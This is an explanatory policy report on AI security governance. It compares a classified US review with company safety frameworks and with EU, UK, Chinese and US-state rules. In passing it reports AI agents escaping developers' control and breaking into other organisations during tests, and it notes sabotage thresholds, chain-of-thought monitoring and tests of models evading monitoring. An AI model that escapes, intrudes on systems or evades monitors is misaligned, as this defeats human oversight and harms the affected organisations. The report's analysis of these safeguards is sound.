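The government has several ways to put pressure on companies that refuse review. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*, the administration seems to govern AI mainly through cybersecurity, national security and procurement rather than through a regulatory regime. Most of these powers predate the executive order, so its clause against mandatory licensing doesn't affect them.

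Export controls are the fastest tool because Commerce can force a model off the market with a private letter to one developer, as it did in June. The developer could challenge the department's disputed authority in court, but it would lose sales during the case. For a company about to launch its main product, a 30-day preview would cost less than those lost sales. Four days after the June directive, the Brennan Center (2026) suggested that the directive might show how the administration would regulate AI.

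Procurement works more slowly and depends on how much a company wants to sell to the government. An agency could require AI suppliers to submit covered models for review as a condition of a contract. No general law would force a developer to take part, but one that refused would lose the sale. The Pentagon used the government's buying power more harshly when it labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because such a label can also discourage military contractors from using the company's products. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI took note of how the government had treated Anthropic in the contract dispute and the export control case. This is a reasonable inference about OpenAI's motives, but the company might have agreed to a limited launch anyway to keep good relations with officials.

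Even a "morally binding" promise could gain some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceiving consumers. If a company told the public that outside auditors had checked its controls when they hadn't, the commission could treat the claim as deceptive. A vague promise to keep robust controls would be harder to challenge, because the commission would have to show what the company had led people to expect.

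Critics conclude that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner, a vice president at the Center for American Progress, made this argument both in Lawfare and for the Center, so the two articles aren't independent support. His main examples, the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the limited launch of GPT-5.6, came before the August framework was finished. They are strong evidence that the government can hold back a model, but they don't show how it treats a developer that declines to take part in the framework. During the GPT-5.6 launch, the White House denied that a release needs its permission.

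A developer deciding whether to submit a model may care less about the legal label than about what it expects officials to do if it refuses. An informal requirement is in one respect worse for the developer than an ordinary licence, for which applicants can usually read the criteria and often appeal a refusal, because a company that holds back a model because of a phone call has no refusal to appeal. The Center for American Progress accepts that the executive branch may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to make any such restriction temporary, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

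## How do official criteria differ from the AI companies' own safety frameworks?

The US government hasn't published its review framework, but three leading developers have published their own rules: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Each company tests its own models against capability thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed one, and judges whether its protections are good enough, so the result is a first-party declaration even when the work is careful.

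Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest on 2 December. Google DeepMind dates version 3.1 of its framework to 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting it by August 2026.

### Which dangers trigger extra protection

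Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It crosses the higher one if a well-funded team could develop a new weapon by using it in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds. Another threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that could plausibly commit sabotage, for instance by manipulating how a company trains its next model.

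The last threshold is for automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better algorithms each year, or 9 in total, then doubling the speed would mean achieving two years' gains, a factor of 81, in one year. In July Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if AI tools only keep progress from slowing, and acknowledged that the threshold had been hard to define measurably.

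None of the policy's four thresholds concerns hacking, so the ability that led the government to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 does not trigger any of them. Anthropic manages this risk in other ways, such as limiting Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, meaning models that speed up AI research. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about legal duties, adds risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

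Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels for misuse, including hacking, and for dangers such as automated AI research. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest revision, the company has added Tracked Capability Levels below them. These start a lighter assessment once a risk becomes significant, before a model becomes critically dangerous.

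The US threshold is based only on cyber ability, so it hardly overlaps with Anthropic's thresholds. A model could be a covered frontier model without reaching any threshold in Anthropic's policy, and the reverse is also possible.

### What each threshold requires

Anthropic promises to maintain what it calls ASL-3 protections for models past its lower weapons threshold. These include classifiers, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, rewards for outsiders who report jailbreaks, and security controls. For models past the higher threshold, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

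Anthropic separates these plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. For models past the thresholds for new weapons and automated research, it recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the level meant to stop standard operations by leading intelligence agencies. But it writes that it "cannot commit" to following the recommendations unilaterally. If the Financial Times' unnamed sources are right, Anthropic's actual security is at least one level below what it recommends for those models.

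In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a policy commitment to keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. This is a serious argument, since one company's strong security does little about a dangerous model at another. But it is a weaker reason for a company to accept poor protection of its own weights, because a thief who fails at the best-defended company may not find an equally capable model elsewhere.

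OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, and its 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls strong enough for that level. Covering development is sensible because models can do damage before release, as they did in the Hugging Face intrusion during internal tests.

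In its safety framework, Google DeepMind bases its security standards for model weights on the type of risk. For misuse, it now sets Security Level 2+, which adds to RAND's SL2 measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. RAND assigns both groups to SL3, so the standard targets some of the same attackers, though DeepMind doesn't claim that it meets SL3 in full. In the framework's February 2025 version, DeepMind recommended up to SL4 for models that could automate AI research.

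### Who decides, and who can change the rules

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. If a decision to proceed rests largely on the argument that competitors' models create much of the risk anyway, both the board and the trust must approve the report. This check is useful because a company can nearly always point to a worse competitor.

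OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of employees, recommends what to do. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it. At Google DeepMind, internal governance bodies review the safety case for a model that has passed a critical capability level.

All three companies can also rewrite their rules. Anthropic's board approves changes after consulting the trust, and the company publishes each new version with a list of changes by the day it takes effect. It has published nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In May 2025, the same month it activated its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft. That may be true, but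 an applicant for an outside certificate couldn't have narrowed the requirement just before the assessment.

Competition can also loosen the companies' rules. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes a provision that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework made the company's adoption of the protocols partly dependent on whether others adopted similar ones.

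Anthropic has tried to use competition to tighten its rules. If it has a clear lead in building a model past the automated-research threshold, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors near that level can make such an argument, it promises to match them, delaying if needed. But if two competitors are close behind and one has poor safeguards, neither promise applies. Anthropic then commits only to "strongly consider" a pause, in the situation where a pause would hurt it most.

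### How the frameworks compare with the US review

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | US review under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Misuse, including hacking; automated research; loss of control | Hacking |
| Threshold | Public, in words | Public, in words; two levels per risk | Public, in words; early levels below the critical ones | Classified |
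| Required protection | ASL-3 protections or better; SL4 only as an industry recommendation | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security Level 2+ for misuse; safeguards before release | No public minimum for the developer |
| Evidence | Tests and a written risk argument, sometimes with outside review | Tests and expert assessments | Tests and a safety case | Classified benchmark; government access for up to 30 days |
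| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | Internal governance bodies | NSA director, on designation only |
| Publication | Policy and redacted risk reports | Framework and safety reports on models | Framework and safety reports on models | Order public; framework and results unpublished |
| Consequence of failure | Company may delay or restrict a model | Company may pause or restrict a model | Company may delay or restrict a model | None in the order; other powers, such as export controls, remain |

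The company frameworks are more detailed on nearly every row, and outsiders can dispute them. For example, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight main claims, including that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. A critic can say which claim is wrong and why, which nobody outside government can do with an NSA determination. Anthropic's reports must also cover certain models that it uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. The US review is built around a planned release, so a developer could avoid it by using its best model only internally.

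Only a government, however, can impose requirements on a developer whose own rules are weak or missing. A government may also know things that no company does. The NSA might learn that a foreign service can already break into a certain kind of system, so a model with that ability adds less danger than its developer fears. Or it might know that an obscure flaw would expose military networks, and so worry about a model that its developer considers ordinary.

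A government can also hold competitors to the same criteria. At present, OpenAI would stop developing a model with extraordinary hacking ability until adequate safeguards were specified, while the same model would cross no threshold in Anthropic's policy. Shared criteria would end that difference, although the improvised decisions of June 2026 show that a single official decision-maker doesn't ensure consistent treatment. Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for their systems' safety and which arguments are adequate.

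### GPT-6 Astra under both sets of rules

GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated Critical for hacking. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that, because of recent evaluations and expert assessments, it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. It paused the model. Under OpenAI's framework, doubt about whether the model had reached the threshold was enough to trigger action, which is appropriate for a threshold of this kind.

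On 18 August the company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was responding by securing the environments where researchers test models and expanding its monitoring of chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the Critical threshold and would need stronger safeguards. OpenAI had released the model by 4 September, according to Fadilpašić's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026).

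The evidence that Astra was dangerous was stronger when OpenAI released it than when the company paused it. The release doesn't contradict OpenAI's framework, which requires stronger protection for a Critical model but doesn't ban it. But OpenAI was working out what a Critical model requires, and rewriting the framework, in the same weeks that it was preparing to sell one. An outsider can't easily tell whether Astra met a fixed standard or OpenAI chose a standard that Astra could meet.

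The US review would instead begin with whether Astra crosses the NSA's classified threshold, which a model well below Critical could do. Officials had already asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company said was below Critical. If the classified threshold is similar to the bar officials used then, Astra would have crossed it before 7 August.

If the NSA did designate Astra, the government could have access for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it. For a full 30 days before 4 September, access would have had to start on 5 August, two days before OpenAI's public warning. So OpenAI would have had to approach the government before announcing its doubts, accept a shorter review, or release the model later.

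The two processes could also reach different decisions because they treat safeguards differently. OpenAI's rules require it to judge safeguards sufficient before release, so a Critical model with weak classifiers should fail. Section 3 of the executive order has no such test, so the same model could complete the 30 days and be released to partners. The government might also delay a well-guarded model because hospitals and banks hadn't yet patched the flaws the model could find. OpenAI's framework gives the company no reliable way to know whether those institutions have patched their systems.

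### Do companies keep to their frameworks?

The Astra pause is some evidence that OpenAI follows its rules even when doing so delays a major product during intense competition. Still, the public knows about the pause, the evaluations and the safeguards mainly from OpenAI.

METR, a non-profit evaluator, independently reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report, with access to the unredacted text. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public version put the acceleration of AI progress at "less than a factor of 2", where 2 is the threshold, while METR calculated that the private figures implied 1.97. The public statement was true, but readers would hardly have guessed how close Anthropic was to the threshold, and METR thought the statement understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold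 by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

Anthropic changed its position in the autumn. In October, it wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it might recognise a significant acceleration only after the fact. On 2 November it added that this had happened before. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The policy allows a finding based on expectation, and waiting for proof could mean acting too late. But the redactions kept METR from sharing some of the forecasts behind such judgments, so the public can't check this finding.

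The episode shows how much an evaluator can add by reading the private version, though it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy. Anthropic must get outside review when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and redactions prevent readers from judging the risk. It also commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. That reviewer doesn't assess whether the resulting decisions were safe, so Anthropic could pass even if its risk report was badly mistaken, as long as the right people signed it on time.

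Much of the remaining evidence is self-assessment. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met a goal for internal attack testing on 6 October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for jailbreaks and compared its findings with those of outsiders in its reward programmes. Unlike many safety promises, the goal was concrete and had a deadline, but Anthropic set it, ran the comparison and judged the result. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes the roadmap and risk reports as gains in transparency but notes that both rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI also thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, though it worries that competitors will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

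*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls it clearly better than its predecessor but objects that it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". If a company can call its safeguards sufficient at any level of confidence, an auditor would struggle to find a release that broke the rule. Official criteria can be just as vague, as Lutnick's finding of "appropriate safeguards" showed.

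### A common limit based on perplexity

In late November OpenAI proposed a measure that could apply to every developer. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Under the proposal, developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a stated milestone.

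To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each token that came next. They average the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the model's loss, or log-perplexity. If the logarithms are natural, raising *e* to the loss gives the perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better. Researchers measure it after pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards to solve problems and act as an assistant.

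OpenAI published this figure for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all measured on the same text from its own codebase. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14%. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts that it is.

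Perplexity is attractive as a threshold because it is a number, whereas the companies' thresholds are descriptions. A developer can also publish it without revealing an attack method, which may not be true of the NSA's benchmark.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve and welcomed shared measures, but objected that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives his main figures, which set loss against scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

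| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also worries that capping pretraining would push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. Nobody can yet compare Anthropic's figures directly with OpenAI's, because each company measures loss on its own data.

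The figures are a strong argument against using loss alone, but Pachocki hadn't proposed that. He had already named advances outside pretraining and the difficulty of comparing companies as weaknesses. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates how much the first weakness matters. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier of such models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it would hold, particularly if a cap gave companies a reason to put all their effort into other methods.

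Kaplan would use three other measurements: a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to the dangers regulators care about but harder to make, as the dispute over 1.97 showed. Training compute, which Mitch and colleagues suggested as a rough measure of risk, now looks less promising. Faisal reports that Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, far below outside estimates.

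A company could also cheat on a perplexity limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might need to read the training code and data to catch a subtler one. Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies could keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was lifted.

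They still support the proposal as one part of a wider set of limits, if a reasonable third party adjudicates it. Pachocki didn't say who the third party would be. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, linked the idea to the White House Accords, under which companies had agreed to develop safety standards, but that leaves open who would read the training code. Kaplan proposes placing third-party auditors inside the companies, where they could check measurements on models that outsiders can't use.

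## What do the European Union, the United Kingdom, China and US states require?

Developers first wrote their safety frameworks voluntarily. In the European Union and California, such a framework is now one of the documents a company uses to show that it obeys the law, and New York will follow on 1 January 2027. China sets numerical pass marks for a model's answers. The United Kingdom relies on tests that developers agree to.

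### The European Union's duty of "adequate" security

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". It presumes a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the provider to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, but the Act doesn't define "adequate". *Recital 115*, an explanatory passage in the Act, extends this protection to the model's whole life where appropriate. It lists theft, accidental leaks and the circumvention of safety measures among the dangers to consider, so "cybersecurity" here covers jailbreaks as well as stolen weights.

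Providers must also evaluate their models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, they should test their models by attacking them before first putting them on the market, through "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. A company can therefore sometimes meet the duty without an outside tester.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these duties into a procedure. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, led the drafting. A company that signs the Safety and Security chapter writes its own framework that defines risk tiers, the protection each tier needs and the criteria for accepting a risk. Before releasing a model, the company identifies and estimates its risks and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds protection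 and repeats the assessment.

The company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, receives an unredacted copy within five business days of that confirmation. The office might therefore have only a week to read a new framework before the release, and the code does not require the office to approve it.

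Under the code, each company must name the attackers that its security measures should stop. These must include insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, roughly the attackers in RAND's SL3. The company must add foreign intelligence services if it expects them to attack. The NSA has warned that they already target AI companies, so a leading developer would struggle to argue that it doesn't expect an attack. ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, notes that the chapter covers physical security and insider risks as well as hacking. The security commitment exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

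### How following the code differs from being certified

A company that signs the code promises to follow a procedure. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code a voluntary tool, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that providers can show compliance by other means. A company that follows every measure might still be breaking the Act, because the code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

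Unlike a certifier, the AI Office does not state that a company has met the criteria. If the office reads a company's framework and doesn't object, the company can't present that as approval, and the office can still open a case later.

Article 55 lets providers rely on the code until a harmonised standard, meaning an official European technical standard, replaces it. Meeting that standard would strengthen a company's legal position, because the Act would presume that the company complied with the duties the standard covered. This presumption would not be a certificate, because it wouldn't require an outside body to check the company first.

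### What the AI Office can do, and has done

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that the amendments postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms that the delay didn't affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

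The amendments strengthened the AI Office. It alone now supervises AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). OpenAI, for instance, would deal with one supervisor for both ChatGPT and the model behind it.

The office prefers to start with talks, or "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. If talks fail, the office can demand information, test the model and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

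The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the source code and weights of a model it is testing, and for access to the servers that host the model. The Commission's testers can inspect and change the model's internal state while they use it. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the testers' activity, which prevents the provider from learning the test questions from the logs.

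The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings if the danger is serious and urgent and it has made at least a preliminary finding that the provider broke the Act. This is the nearest European equivalent to the American recall of Fable 5. If the Commission later proposes a fine, the company gets at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the file, whereas Anthropic had no comparable procedure in June.

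According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. So far this process collects only the developers' own accounts, and the office would have to use its testing powers to check them.

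When asked about OpenAI's escaped agents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned the strongest of these powers, saying that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that by mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their models' break-ins at other organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

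The investigation may reveal a large gap in the Act. The break-ins happened during tests, and lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption leaves the office without authority over testing. If they are right, the office could punish a company for poor safeguards on a product but not for losing control of an unreleased model. A reasonable reply is that Article 55 covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as its sale and use, and that under Recital 115 providers should report serious incidents that development causes. The exemption is also harder to invoke for a model that was already on the European market when the company tested it.

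Staffing may limit the office more than the law does. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October about loss-of-control incidents. Most of its members work in academia, so they can help interpret evidence but are unlikely to replace full-time inspectors.

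### The United Kingdom's testing by agreement

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) sets voluntary security criteria for AI in general. It covers dangers such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data, and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that the model will read.

The government wants the code to help create a global standard through ETSI, a European standards body. An assessor could then certify products against that standard. But the standard is meant to set baseline requirements, which a company could meet without being able to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing its weights.

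The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models. It has no statutory powers, so it needs a developer's agreement to examine an unreleased model. It can report what it finds, as it did with the Zero Energy results, but it can't stop a release. Its tests of Fable 5 before the June launch gave Anthropic evidence to cite, but they weren't an approval.

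The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on defending against cyber attacks and helps them respond to serious ones. It could warn an AI company that hackers were trying to steal its model weights, but it isn't a regulator and can't fine the company for ignoring its advice.

Voluntary testing may make a developer more willing to show an unfinished model, with its faults, because the tester can't punish it. But the developer also decides which models the institute sees and for how long, and a company with poor safeguards has the most reason to refuse. Britain's institute can't compel companies to take part, though it is well funded compared with CAISI. The EU's enforcer can compel companies but may lack the staff to test their models.

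### China's pass marks

China's Interim Measures of 2023 require a provider to complete a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before it offers the public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people. The measures govern services directly and separate technical requirements supply the practical detail, according to Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which discusses an earlier draft of those requirements.

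The detailed requirements are now in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafters included a police research institute and several companies that sell AI services, such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek. The standard is formally a recommendation, but Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology vendor, notes that such a standard becomes an obligation in practice when the regulator relies on it.

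An appendix gives methods for assessing a service, with minimum samples and scores:

| What the assessor measures | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers to risky questions, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Acceptable answers to risky questions, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals of questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% |
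| Refusals of questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% |
| Acceptable training data, judged by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% |
| Acceptable training data, judged by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% |

A model has to pass every test of its answers, so it fails if people accept 905 of 1,000 answers but the software accepts only 895. The limit on unnecessary refusals rules out a model that refuses everything. The questions a model should answer include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it can't pass by avoiding sensitive subjects.

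These scores mostly measure whether the content is acceptable to the state. The first of the standard's 31 listed risks is incitement to subvert state power, and others include discrimination, breaches of commercial law and violations of other people's rights. Some entries, such as those on terrorism and national security, might cover help with an attack, but none mentions hacking or biological weapons. The Chinese word *ānquán* can mean safety or security. The drafters' English title uses "security", but the American translators chose "safety" because most of the text isn't about deliberate attacks.

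Some of the standard concerns security in the narrower sense. Providers must check models for backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks and separate the computers that train a model from those that run it. But the standard doesn't set a minimum level of resistance to jailbreaks or specify which attackers the weights must be protected against. DeepSeek helped write the standard, yet a public jailbreak worked on its V4-Pro model in FAR.AI's tests. A model could be vulnerable to such a jailbreak and still refuse 95% of plainly worded questions.

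The scores are also weaker evidence than they look. The standard describes how to build the bank of test questions and suggests using such a bank to improve the model before testing it again. A provider that used the same questions to improve and retest the model would be training on the test, although the standard requires monthly updates to the bank. And with a sample of 300 questions, a model that would refuse 94% of all the questions it should refuse, just below the pass mark, would still pass by chance about 28% of the time.

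Still, a Chinese developer can find out the required score before it applies, unlike an American developer facing the NSA's classified threshold. The Chinese developer can also run the tests itself, and the standard calls for new in-house assessments after important updates. If a provider launches without the required assessment and filing, regulators can order corrections or suspend the service. The standard's translators doubt that its stricter measures are enforceable, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

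### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". The developer must update it at least once a year. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* adds that the framework must cover the use of outside assessors and the risks of models the developer uses only internally.

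The company still chooses how strong its protection will be. For example, a framework has to address insiders, but the law doesn't specify how skilled an insider the defences must stop. Anthropic's 2025 decision to drop sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard would therefore be hard to challenge under it.

Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model and tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents. The state Attorney General enforces the law through civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). These go up to $1 million per violation, very little for a company that can spend far more on training one model.

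A large developer can also incur a penalty for failing to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary promise legally binding, but it gives companies a reason to promise less. If a framework states that 40 people have access to the weights, the Attorney General can prove a breach by finding a forty-first, but a breach is much harder to prove if the framework promises only "appropriate access controls". The California Governor's Office (2025) quotes experts who advised the state as saying that the law moves towards "trust but verify". The law protects whistleblowers, who might reveal a breach, but it doesn't require anyone independent to certify that a company's framework is adequate or that the company follows it.

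The law may also miss some of the strongest models. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. Anthropic has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26. If its figures include all the training that the law counts, the company could release some of those models without the report that SB 53 requires. In the findings that introduce *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature expected that future dangers outside the law might come from smaller companies or from models behind the frontier, but it didn't mention leading developers that need less computing power.

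New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is not yet in force. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that the original bill lacked "adequate specificity". The amendments she signed in March 2026 bring it close to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, as Davis Polk's *New York Joins California* (2026) describes, and developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation.

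The most important difference is who enforces the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will have the power to make rules. The department already enforces detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers. It might use the new power to specify more precisely what developers must disclose about their security, which would make it harder for companies to rely on vague promises.

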